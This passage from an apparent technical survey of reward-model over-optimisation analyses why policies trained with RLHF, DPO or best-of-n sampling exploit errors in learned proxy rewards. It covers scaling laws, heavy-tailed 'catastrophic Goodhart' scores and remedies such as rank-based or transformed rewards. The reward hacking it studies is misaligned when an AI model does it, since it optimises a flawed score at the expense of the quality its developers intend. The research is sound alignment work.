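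The data limit the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The labels give no information about any other response, so choosing one gives no expected gain. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are candidates for the prompt. The policy therefore can't do better than pick the best of about 2pM draws from a normal distribution, which exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) on average.

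This argument also holds if annotators report the exact gold score of every response they see, so richer labels cannot raise the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues come close to it with comparisons alone. They compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, so 5,000 comparisons are enough to rank 100 responses. Their policy draws a random group of about e^K of these responses and picks the highest-ranked. For large budgets, its gain approaches σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}), which for fixed p is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. In this model, exact scores could therefore eventually improve on comparisons by at most about 41%. The result also holds for noisy labels that follow the Bradley-Terry formula, although these may require more comparisons.

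The ceiling rises very slowly with the amount of data. The table assumes that 1% of responses are candidates for any given prompt. It also shows the KL budget at which the data become the tighter limit and the best-of-n setting that uses about that much KL.

| Comparisons | Highest possible gain, in standard deviations | KL budget, in nats | Equivalent n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 56 |
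| 10,000 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 545 |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 5,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.5 | 9.9 | 54,000 |

A thousand times as much data raises the ceiling by 80%. Doubling the ceiling from its value at 1,000 comparisons would take about 9.7 million comparisons. The formula also suggests raising the KL budget by about 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in data.

### Testing the law on reward models

Aouad and colleagues then tested whether real reward models improve at this rate. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores and labelled 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters and trained with the pairwise logistic loss on 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

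To evaluate each proxy, they generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and optimised using either best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, or exponential tilting, which applies the exact solution of KL-penalised training given earlier to this fixed set of responses. For each proxy they tried many strengths of optimisation and recorded the highest average gold score.

These peaks grew about as fast as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy with best-of-n, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation between ten training-set sizes, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. With exponential tilting, the √(log M) line explained 99.1%. For the larger proxies, it explained 98.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and at least 97.0% at 4 billion under both methods. After Bradley-Terry noise changed about a third of the labels, it still explained between 94.7% and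 96.3% for the two smaller proxies.

The data don't clearly distinguish √(log M) from log M. The logarithmic law explained 99.0% of the variation in the first case and fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, but with noiseless labels, statistical tests favoured the square-root law for the two larger proxies. If developers increased the data another thousandfold, from 300,000 to 300 million comparisons, the square-root law predicts a further gain 85% as large as the gain over the whole experiment, while the logarithmic law predicts one 111% as large.

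The fits for best-of-n and exponential tilting were similar, which suggests that the effect of data doesn't depend much on whether the optimiser uses the size of the scores. However, each method had its own fitted line, so the two may have reached different gold scores even though both fitted well. Trying many strengths of tilting also cancels any uniform stretching of the proxy scores, which removes one way a wrong scale could do harm. Every proxy learned from pairs, so the experiment doesn't compare ranking with regression.

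### Generalisation and the fall after the peak

The theory explains the experiment less directly than the close fit suggests. In the model, comparisons help only when a response that annotators compared reappears as a candidate. The experiment used new prompts and new responses, so the proxies could help only by generalising from the training data. The model excludes such generalisation because it assumes that all gold scores are independent. If the gold score were instead a weighted sum of ten features, a few thousand comparisons might be enough to estimate the weights and rank responses that no annotator had seen. The data limit would then be too pessimistic, though the KL limit would still hold if the gold scores of the reference policy's responses were normally distributed. For the four prompts Aouad and colleagues examined, the distributions were somewhat skewed towards low scores.

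Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make the same independence assumption in a model of an agent that maximises its proxy without any KL limit. They calculate how many bits of information about the gold score the proxy must contain for the agent to avoid catastrophe, which they define as doing worse than a chosen safety threshold. That number is inversely proportional to the chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. If that chance is at most one in a million, the threshold is 0.5, and optimising an unrelated objective is worth about 0.01, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. Each label supplies at most one bit, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 million comparisons.

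Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that independence rules out generalisation, and they extend the proof to clusters of outcomes that share the same gold score. They argue that the requirement stays large because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. But the clusters are still independent, so the extension doesn't cover a gold score that depends on a few features that all outcomes share. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a proxy with very little information can improve on the agent's starting point if a KL penalty keeps optimisation weak enough.

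The law of Aouad and colleagues describes the highest gold score a policy can reach, but not how far the score falls if optimisation continues. In their theoretical construction it never falls, because the proxy score of each response is its expected gold score given the labels, so raising the average proxy score raises the average gold score by the same amount. Over-optimisation requires a proxy that systematically overrates some of the responses the optimiser selects. Policies optimised against two different reward models could therefore reach the same peak gold score but fall by very different amounts afterwards.

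Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy and leave that to future work. Both of their optimisers choose among at most 8,192 responses per prompt, all sampled from the reference policy. A policy trained by gradient updates can learn to give responses that would almost never appear in such a sample, and the reward model may be least reliable on those.

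## Whether optimisers exploit errors of scale or errors of order

Best-of-n picks the response with the highest proxy score out of n, so rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't change its choice. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount. Scale errors alone therefore can't cause over-optimisation in best-of-n. If the gold score falls as n grows, order errors must be responsible.

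### A proxy that orders 98% of pairs correctly

Suppose the reference policy gives one of 1,000 equally likely answers to a prompt. The gold scores of 990 answers are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the proxy ranks these answers correctly. The other ten have a gold score of 0, but the proxy ranks them at the top. Of the 499,500 possible pairs, the proxy misorders only the 9,900 that contain one answer from each group, so its pairwise accuracy is about 98%.

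Best-of-n returns a worthless answer whenever its n draws include one. The chance that they include none is 0.99ⁿ, and the best of n evenly spread scores averages n/(n + 1). The expected gold score is therefore about

0.99ⁿ · n/(n + 1)

| n | Chance of returning a worthless answer | Expected gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

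The gold score peaks at nine or ten draws, and from 69 draws onwards best-of-n does worse than a single random draw. The table would be the same whether the worthless answers had proxy scores barely above the rest or a million times higher.

A less accurate proxy can be safer. Suppose the gold scores of 1,000 answers run evenly from 0 to 1, and the proxy ranks the better half correctly but puts the worse half in random order. It misorders about one pair in eight, yet the answer chosen by best-of-10 sampling has an expected gold score of 0.91, and larger samples raise it further. Average accuracy doesn't show whether the errors lift poor answers to the top.

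### How the gold score rises and falls

The founding experiment on over-optimisation included best-of-n, which uses only the order of candidates, so it tested whether such an optimiser avoids over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against proxies trained on 90,000 comparisons. A gold-standard reward model labelled the comparisons, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the winner. They then tracked the gold score as they increased n or continued reinforcement learning with PPO.

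With d = √KL, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α governs the early improvement and β the later decline, but their values differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, and the second can't hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the best-of-n formula using only data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

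The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and loses its whole gain at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and so four times the KL divergence. If the gold score peaks at 2 nats (n ≈ 19), it returns to its starting value at 8 nats (n ≈ 8,100). The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and loses its whole gain at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the gold score declined more slowly. More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely improved on chance. Training once on 8,000 comparisons helped, but going over the same 2,000 four times didn't.

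One riddle in the experiment asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10, best-of-n chose "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it chose a muddled answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. A proxy that scored the tornado only slightly above the sponge would have led to the same choice. (With n = 30,000, it chose a pothole, which the gold model liked slightly better than the sponge. Single prompts don't follow the smooth average curves.)

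Gao and colleagues attribute the decline under best-of-n mainly to responses unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped being useful. The scale of the proxy scores can't have caused the decline, and neither can label noise, since the labels had none.

Reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores, so scale errors could have made its results worse. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the curves for reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much alike, and reinforcement learning peaked slightly higher. Aouad and colleagues also found that best-of-n and exponential tilting improved with more data at similar rates. Order errors therefore seem to explain much of the decline in both methods. However, all these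 proxies learned from the pairwise logistic loss, and another loss might have produced fewer order errors at the top of the ranking.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods such as DPO have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, still found over-optimisation in three of these methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, at seven strengths of the drift penalty, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

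As the policies moved further from the reference policy, their win rates rose and then fell. With a loose limit on drift, the largest models often did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, and about as well as a quadratic in √KL.

Rafailov and colleagues blame a loss that leaves too much of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and two annotators disagree about whether A or B is better, while nobody judges C. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. The trained policy can split all its probability equally between A and B, or give them equally tiny probabilities and put nearly everything on C. The comparisons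 contain no information about whether C is excellent or terrible.

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens between the implicit rewards of the better and the worse response. SLiC's loss stops falling once the gap reaches a set margin, and IPO's rises again if the gap exceeds the margin. IPO over-optimised less than the others, and its largest model hardly over-optimised at all, which suggests that limiting the gap can help. But IPO also drifted less at the same penalty strength, so the benefit may have come from staying closer to the reference policy. SLiC performed much like DPO, so removing the incentive to widen the gap beyond the margin was not enough.

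Among models of the same size, the researchers also found no clear relationship between how accurately the implicit reward ordered preference pairs and how good the policy was.

### Best-of-n with imperfect reward models

Later work explains when the decline occurs. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write Q(u) for the average gold score of responses at percentile u of the proxy's ranking, where u runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The expected gold score under best-of-n is then

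∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

The factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ is the density of the winning response's percentile, derived earlier. As n grows, it concentrates near u = 1, and by n = 69 half of its mass lies in the top 1%. In the 1,000-answer example, Q rises from 0 to 1 over the first 99% of the ranking and then drops to 0, and the integral gives the formula used for the table. Gui and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the expected gold score changes direction no more often than Q does, so it can fall only if Q falls somewhere.

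In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that for any bounded gold score, the expected score either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. A counterexample is a proxy for which responses have a gold score of 0 below the median proxy score, 1 from there to the 90th percentile, 0 up to the 99.9th percentile and 1 above it. The expected gold score rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.10 at n = 100, then rises to almost 1 at n = 10,000. A developer who stopped at the first peak would miss a much higher score, although reaching it here would take thousands of draws.

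When the gold score has a single peak as n increases, Khalaf and colleagues' method can find it. They convert proxy scores to percentiles and use a sample of gold scores to calculate the best n. They tested this on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each, using small proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. In runs where the gold score rose and then fell, choosing n this way avoided the fall. The method uses only the order of the proxy scores, but it needs gold scores to detect where that order is wrong.

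With stronger reward models and a small n, declines appear to be rare. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five tasks with checkable answers, with 32 responses to each prompt. In 59 combinations, the four top-ranked responses were correct at least as often as the average response. All six exceptions involved writing short programs. In three of them, best-of-n lowered accuracy from the start, and by n = 32 the drop was 16.5 percentage points with Starling-7B, 17.1 with InternLM2-7B and 7.6 with the far larger Nemotron-340B.

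Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as accuracy at the top at predicting where limiting n would help. Real reward models that rank badly at the top therefore seem to rank badly elsewhere too, unlike the proxy in the 1,000-answer example. But limiting n clearly helped in only nine of the 130 test cases, and a pool of 32 responses is too small to reveal errors confined to the top 1%. In the 1,000-answer example, the top eighth of the ranking has an average gold score of 0.87, so this check would miss the problem with a proxy that ruins best-of-100.

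Measuring the proxy's errors purely by order doesn't remove the problem either. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) let ε be the proportion of typical pairs that the proxy misorders. They judge a policy by how often its response beats one from the reference policy, which also depends only on order. Best-of-n makes any response at most n times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so the win rate the proxy predicts can exceed the true one by at most about n·ε. In the 1,000-answer example with n = 10, this bound is 20 percentage points, and the actual gap is 9 (91% predicted, 82% true). With n = 100 the bound is 200 points, which is too large to be useful, and the true win rate is 37% against a predicted 99%.

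Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is nearly optimal by this measure. They also propose a version that doesn't deteriorate as n grows. It generates many responses and returns a random one from the top fraction of the ranking. In the 1,000-answer example, choosing from the top 10% gives an expected gold score of 0.86, better than best-of-n at its peak. Choosing from the top 1% gives 0, so the developer must still decide how far up the ranking to trust the proxy.

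Other remedies, like Huang and colleagues' threshold rule, use more information than the ranking. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a form of pessimism that works with a single reward model and doesn't require retraining it.

### Extreme scores at almost no KL cost

Ranking has a clear advantage when a few proxy scores are enormous. In reinforcement learning, if a response scores a million and the policy gives it one time in a thousand, that response still adds a thousand to the policy's average reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty may do almost nothing to stop a policy from exploiting such scores. The result applies when the proxy scores of the reference policy's responses have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a score above t eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a.

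The proof changes the reference policy so that scores above some high value t have a total probability of c/t, and leaves relative probabilities on each side of t alone. If scores average zero under the reference policy, this raises the average by nearly c or more, since a probability of c/t multiplied by a score of at least t is at least c. Writing F(t) for the original chance of a score above t, the KL divergence is approximately

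(c/t) · log[(c/t) / F(t)]

With a heavy tail, this goes to zero as t grows. The table uses c = 10 and compares a power-law tail, F(t) = 1/t³, with an exponential tail, F(t) = e⁻ᵗ, which isn't heavy by this definition.

| Score threshold t | Probability of exceeding it after the change | KL divergence with a power-law tail | KL divergence with an exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
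| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 nats | 10 nats |
| 10 million | 1 in a million | 0.00003 nats | 10 nats |

Every row adds about 10 points or more of proxy reward. With the power-law tail, the KL divergence needed for this falls almost to zero, and because c can be any number, even a very tight limit on KL divergence doesn't limit the average proxy reward. If the extreme scores are errors, the policy's average gold score hardly changes, because it still behaves like the reference policy almost all the time. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The exact solution for KL-penalised training is also undefined, because the average of exp(r/τ) over the reference policy is infinite for every temperature τ.

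The theorem proves only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. The scores that Starling-7B gave to 16,000 texts from a chat model were roughly normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. A stronger search might find more extreme scores. As a different safeguard, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which limits the reward at any fixed budget for a broad class of tails.

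### What a bounded rank score prevents

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart. One way to bound it is to replace each response's proxy score with its percentile under the reference policy, which runs from 0 to 1. Moving one part in 10,000 of the probability to the top of the ranking then raises the average reward by at most 0.0001, instead of 10 or more. More generally, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average percentile to √(KL/2), which goes to zero as the divergence does. At a divergence of 0.0024 nats, the gain is at most 0.035.

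This protection helps even when the order is wrong. Suppose the ten worthless answers in the 1,000-answer example have proxy scores of 1,000, while the others score between 0 and 1. With raw scores and τ = 1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty gives a worthless answer almost every time. With percentiles and the same τ, it does so 1.6% of the time, and its expected gold score is 0.57, slightly above the reference policy's.

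But the worthless answers still have the highest percentiles, so stronger optimisation makes them more likely to be chosen. Lowering τ to 0.1 raises the expected gold score to 0.81, but the score falls to 0.36 at τ = 0.01 and almost to zero at τ = 0.001. The divergences at these three settings are about 1.3, 3.6 and 5.9 nats. Best-of-n with n = 10, 100 and 1,000 has similar divergences and nearly the same gold scores. The bounded score keeps the policy from collapsing onto the worthless answers under weak optimisation, but under strong optimisation the gold score declines as it does with best-of-n.

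Bounding the score also can't correct ranking errors caused by heavy-tailed noise. Gui and colleagues consider proxy scores that equal a bounded gold score plus independent noise. With normal noise, the gold score under best-of-n still rises, but with heavy-tailed noise it eventually returns to the reference policy's average, because the highest-ranked responses are there almost entirely by chance. In simulations with the heaviest-tailed noise, this decline began before n = 512, and converting the scores to percentiles would not have changed it because percentiles preserve the order.

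Over-optimisation does not require heavy tails either. Suppose half of all responses are good, with proxy scores normally distributed around 1 with standard deviation 1. The other half are bad, with scores normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation 2. Good responses then make up 62% of those scoring above 1, 25% of those above 3 and 0.5% of those above 5, because the bad responses' scores vary more. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, because the reward models that Kwa's group tested seemed to have light tails.

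Bounding the reward has a drawback when large values are real rather than errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. If its reward stops rising beyond some profit and stops falling beyond some loss, the agent has no reason to seek exceptional gains or avoid ruinous losses.

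## Why invariance to rescaling fails for a learned policy

If a proxy ranks responses in the same order as the gold score, best-of-n chooses the same response with either. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that no other reward model could do better for best-of-n. Policy training depends on more than order, because its objective averages scores over many outputs and weighs them against a KL penalty. Two proxies with the same order can therefore produce different policies, and training on one of them may lower the gold score.

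### An average depends on more than order

Suppose policy A always gives an output with a gold score of 6, while policy B gives outputs scoring 0 or 10 with equal probability. A is better, because B averages only 5. A proxy that lowers the 6 to 2 and leaves the other two scores unchanged ranks the three outputs correctly, but it gives A an average of 2 and B an average of 5.

Only positive affine rescalings, h(s) = a·s + b with a > 0, preserve the order of all such averages. For example, a gamble with a 60% chance of 10 and a 40% chance of 0 averages 6, so it ties with a guaranteed 6. A rescaling that preserves every comparison must preserve this tie, so h(6) must lie 60% of the way from h(0) to h(10). The same argument applies to every other score between 0 and 10, so h must be a straight line. Skalse and colleagues prove a version of this for agents that act over many steps, building on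 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 theory of choice under risk.

Skalse and colleagues treat the problem as one of partial identifiability. Preference data rarely determine a reward completely, because several rewards would have produced the same data. For each use of a reward, though, certain changes to the reward don't affect the result. The data are sufficient for that use if these include every change the data can't rule out. The table applies this to the simplest case, one response to one prompt.

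| Data or use | Changes to the reward that make no difference |
|---|---|
| Data: unlimited comparisons without errors | Any monotone rescaling |
| Data: unlimited comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise at a known level | Adding a constant |
| Use: finding the best response | Any monotone rescaling |
| Use: ranking policies by average reward | Adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number |
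| Use: computing the best policy under a KL penalty with fixed τ | Adding a constant |

Error-free comparisons are therefore enough to find the best response, but not to rank policies or find the best policy under a KL penalty. Comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise are enough for all three, provided people's mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Skalse and colleagues prove the last row for policies trained with a bonus for randomness, which is equivalent here to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy.

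For agents that act over many steps, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates that two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by no more than a positive factor and two kinds of change. The first adds and subtracts amounts that cancel out over a whole run, apart from a term fixed by the starting state. The second moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's expected reward. The condition does not include curved rescalings, so they can change how policies are ranked.

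### When a policy can't simply give the best output

A correct order would be enough if a policy could put all its probability on the best output for every prompt, because its averages would then contain only the best scores. A KL penalty prevents this. Moving all the probability to a response that the reference policy produces one time in a million gives a KL divergence of 13.8 nats. At τ = 1, that response must score 13.8 points higher than all the others to receive half the probability.

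Shared parameters also prevent invariance to rescaling. Suppose the reference policy's answers to two prompts both have a gold score of 6, and a single update to the network would raise one to 10 and lower the other to 0. The update lowers the average gold score from 6 to 5. Now suppose the proxy gives answers with gold scores of 0, 6 and 10 scores of 0, 2 and 10. It orders every pair of answers correctly, even across the two prompts, but the update raises the average proxy score from 2 to 5, so training would make the change. Whitfill and Slocum's argument about stakes that differ between prompts is related.

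Chance can have the same effect when an action has several possible results, for example when an agent must choose between a safe step worth 6 and a gamble that yields either 0 or 10. Skalse and colleagues point out that in such environments, error-free comparisons of outcomes may not be enough to find even the optimal policy.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) formalises such reversals by calling two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the average of one and lowers the average of the other. Over the set of all policies, two rewards can avoid this only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same average. By this definition, replacing scores of 0, 6 and 10 with 0, 2 and 10 makes a hackable proxy, even though it keeps the scores in the same order.

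This standard is demanding because it counts a reversal between any two policies, however unlikely training is to move from one to the other. The result also changes if the developer chooses from a finite list of policies, such as saved versions of a model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows, in a corrected theorem for that case, that under a mild condition every reward has at least one non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but doesn't rank the policies identically. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular rescaling is such a proxy.

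### Scale acts as temperature

Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/τ), where r is the reward and τ is the temperature. Multiplying every reward by ten therefore has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten.

Suppose the reference policy gives three outputs with equal probability and gold scores of 0, 1 and 2. The table compares a proxy that reproduces these scores with one that raises the top score to 10.

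| Proxy scores | τ | Probability of bottom, middle and top output | KL divergence | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 9%, 24%, 67% | 0.27 nats | 1.58 |
| 0, 1, 10 | 1 | under 0.1%, under 0.1%, over 99.9% | 1.10 nats | 2.00 |
| 0, 1, 10 | 6.3 | 14%, 17%, 69% | 0.27 nats | 1.55 |

The stretched proxy gives a higher gold score at τ = 1, because its top output is the best one, but it also moves the policy four times as far from the reference in KL divergence. If one nat of divergence offsets one point of gold score for the developer, the policy trained on the unstretched proxy is worth 1.58 − 0.27 = 1.31. The policy trained on the stretched proxy is worth only 0.90, less than the 1.00 of the untrained reference policy. The wrong scale therefore makes training move the policy too far, even though the gold score improves.

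Raising the temperature to 6.3 brings the divergence back to 0.27 nats and leaves the gold score only 0.03 points below the first policy's. No temperature reproduces the first policy exactly, because the proxy gap between the top and middle outputs is now nine times the gap between the middle and bottom ones. But in this example, retuning the temperature removes nearly all the harm.

Retuning the temperature τ works less well across many prompts, because they all share one value. If the score gaps on one prompt are ten times too large, the policy trains on that prompt as though τ were ten times lower. The policy may then change drastically on that prompt and hardly at all on one where the gaps are too small. Bradley-Terry training can produce these differences in scale, because the score gaps on consistently labelled pairs keep growing as training continues.

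The comparison with temperature describes the best policy for a given objective, and training may not reach it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/τ), so k rounds multiply them by exp(k·r/τ), which is equivalent to dividing τ by k. In experiments, resetting the reference policy and lowering τ gave the proxy rewards that this equivalence predicts, but resetting gave a significantly higher gold score. Effective temperature alone therefore doesn't determine how much a policy exploits its reward model.

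### Changing the scale of a real reward model

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested whether a monotone rescaling changes the result of RLHF. They point out that Bradley-Terry scores exaggerate small differences between very good responses. Suppose one response beats a reference answer 99% of the time and another 99.9%. Their scores differ by 2.3, so at τ = 1 training multiplies the odds of the better response over the other by about 10. People would barely notice the difference, and a learned reward model probably can't detect it reliably.

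Their alternative reward is

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

where r_ref(x) is the score of a good reference answer to the same prompt. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability of beating the reference answer. In the example, u changes the odds by a factor of only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Far below the reference score, u rises almost as fast as r, but above it, u quickly levels off. The order of responses to each prompt stays the same.

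Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO against reward models of 220 million parameters, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They evaluated the policies with two larger models not used in training. The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward at every level of KL divergence. Because they compared policies that had drifted equally far, a change in overall temperature can't explain the improvement.

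The policies trained on the transformed reward also relied less on known shortcuts, such as using lists to make a response look helpful or advising people to consult a professional to make it look harmless. When Wang and colleagues matched policies by KL divergence, the transformed reward produced fewer responses with very high proxy scores and fewer with very low ones.

The choice of reference score matters because Bradley-Terry training determines the scores for each prompt only up to an additive constant. Subtracting r_ref without the log-sigmoid did not change performance, as expected, because a constant for each prompt does not affect the best policy. Applying the log-sigmoid to the raw scores was worse than using them unchanged, because the curve then flattened at an arbitrary point for each prompt. Two rescalings can therefore preserve the order of responses to every prompt and still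 have opposite effects on the policy.

Scale can even affect best-of-n if developers add several rewards together. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference answer on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. The sums of their Bradley-Terry scores are equal. The sum of the transformed scores is higher for the first response because, if the two judgements are independent, it has an 81% chance of winning on both counts, compared with 45% for the second. The transformation therefore changes how the sums rank the responses, even though it preserves the order within each reward. In tests with up to 191 candidates, the transformed sum also gave better results than a weighted sum of raw scores.

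### Reward variance and the speed of learning

A training run lasts for a limited number of steps, so a reward model must also help the policy improve quickly. Razin and colleagues show that the speed of improvement depends on reward variance, the variance of the proxy scores among the responses a policy gives to a prompt. If the policy's usual responses all have nearly the same score, the objective is almost flat and the policy improves slowly.

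The simplest case is a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number, or logit, for each response. The derivative of the average reward with respect to the logit of response y is

π(y|x) · (r(x, y) − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward under the current policy. Squaring these derivatives and adding them up gives a total no larger than the reward variance, because π(y|x)² is never larger than π(y|x). The length of the gradient therefore can't exceed the standard deviation of the rewards.

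Razin and colleagues extend this to ordinary language models and prove that the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins. Let V be the average reward variance under the initial policy, over all the training prompts. The training time t needed to raise the average reward by a chosen amount γ satisfies

t ≥ C · V^(−1/3)

The factor C depends on γ, the KL penalty, the maximum length of a response and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. The bound applies to the gold score as well as the proxy score, however accurate the proxy is. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, but real training estimates gradients from samples.

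A second theorem shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can teach more slowly than a very inaccurate one. It concerns tabular policies and the time needed to raise the gold score on one prompt by γ. For any number T ≥ 1, however large, there are two reward models such that

perfectly accurate model: t ≥ 2N · (1 − e^(−γ/2)) · T

inaccurate model: t ≤ K / π₀(y*|x)

Here N is the number of training prompts, and y* is a response whose gold score exceeds the initial average by more than γ. K doesn't depend on T. The second inequality requires a small enough KL penalty. The inaccurate model orders at most a fraction 2/M of the response pairs correctly, where M is the number of possible responses, so with 1,000 responses it orders at most 0.2% of pairs correctly.

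In the proof, the accurate model gives every response a score between 0 and 1/T, in the correct order. The inaccurate model gives y* a score of 1 and all other responses scores close to 0, mostly in the wrong order. A policy trained on the inaccurate model soon learns to give y*, which is a good response, so the thousands of order errors among the other responses do no harm. This is the reverse of the earlier 1,000-answer example, where a proxy with 98% accuracy ranked worthless answers at the top.

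Multiplying the accurate model's scores by T could make the policy in this proof learn much faster. Other cases of low variance are harder to fix. If a reward model distinguishes only between responses that the policy almost never gives, its variance stays low until the policy changes. Razin and colleagues use this to prove that the best reward model depends on the initial policy. If one model rewards only response A and another rewards only response B, the policy learns quickly from a model when it already gives the rewarded response fairly often, and very slowly when it almost never does.

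In the other direction, *MMR1* (2025) proves that for REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, the expected improvement in reward from training on a prompt has a lower bound proportional to the reward variance on that prompt. High variance therefore helps training increase the reward it optimises, but neither result implies that this reward agrees with the gold score.

### Experiments on accuracy and variance

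To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several rewards. The reward model ArmoRM supplied the gold scores. The team trained five proxies with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. These differed in the share of prompts whose training pairs came from the policy itself (on-policy) instead of an existing dataset (off-policy). A sixth reward was the gold score multiplied by 0.001 on half the prompts, which preserves the order of responses to each prompt. The team normalised all the rewards to the same overall scale.

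| Reward used for training | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% on-policy prompts | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold score, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold score | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the shrunken gold score raised the true gold score significantly more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of epochs, one proxy even did better than training on the gold score itself. With longer training, the gold score under the proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained on accurate rewards generally reached a given gold score with less KL divergence.

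The result for the shrunken gold score reflects both slower learning and a KL penalty that is stronger relative to the reward. On half the prompts, the rewards are 1,000 times smaller but the KL penalty is unchanged, so the effective temperature is 1,000 times higher. Even unlimited training would leave the policy close to the reference policy on those prompts. The experiment confirms that a correct order within each prompt is not enough, but it doesn't isolate the effect of slower learning.

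Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment in other setups. The table shows how strongly reward variance, measured before training, correlated with the gains after one epoch. The last column uses the average of reward variance and accuracy instead.

| Set-up | Variance and proxy gain | Variance and gold gain | Variance plus accuracy, and gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
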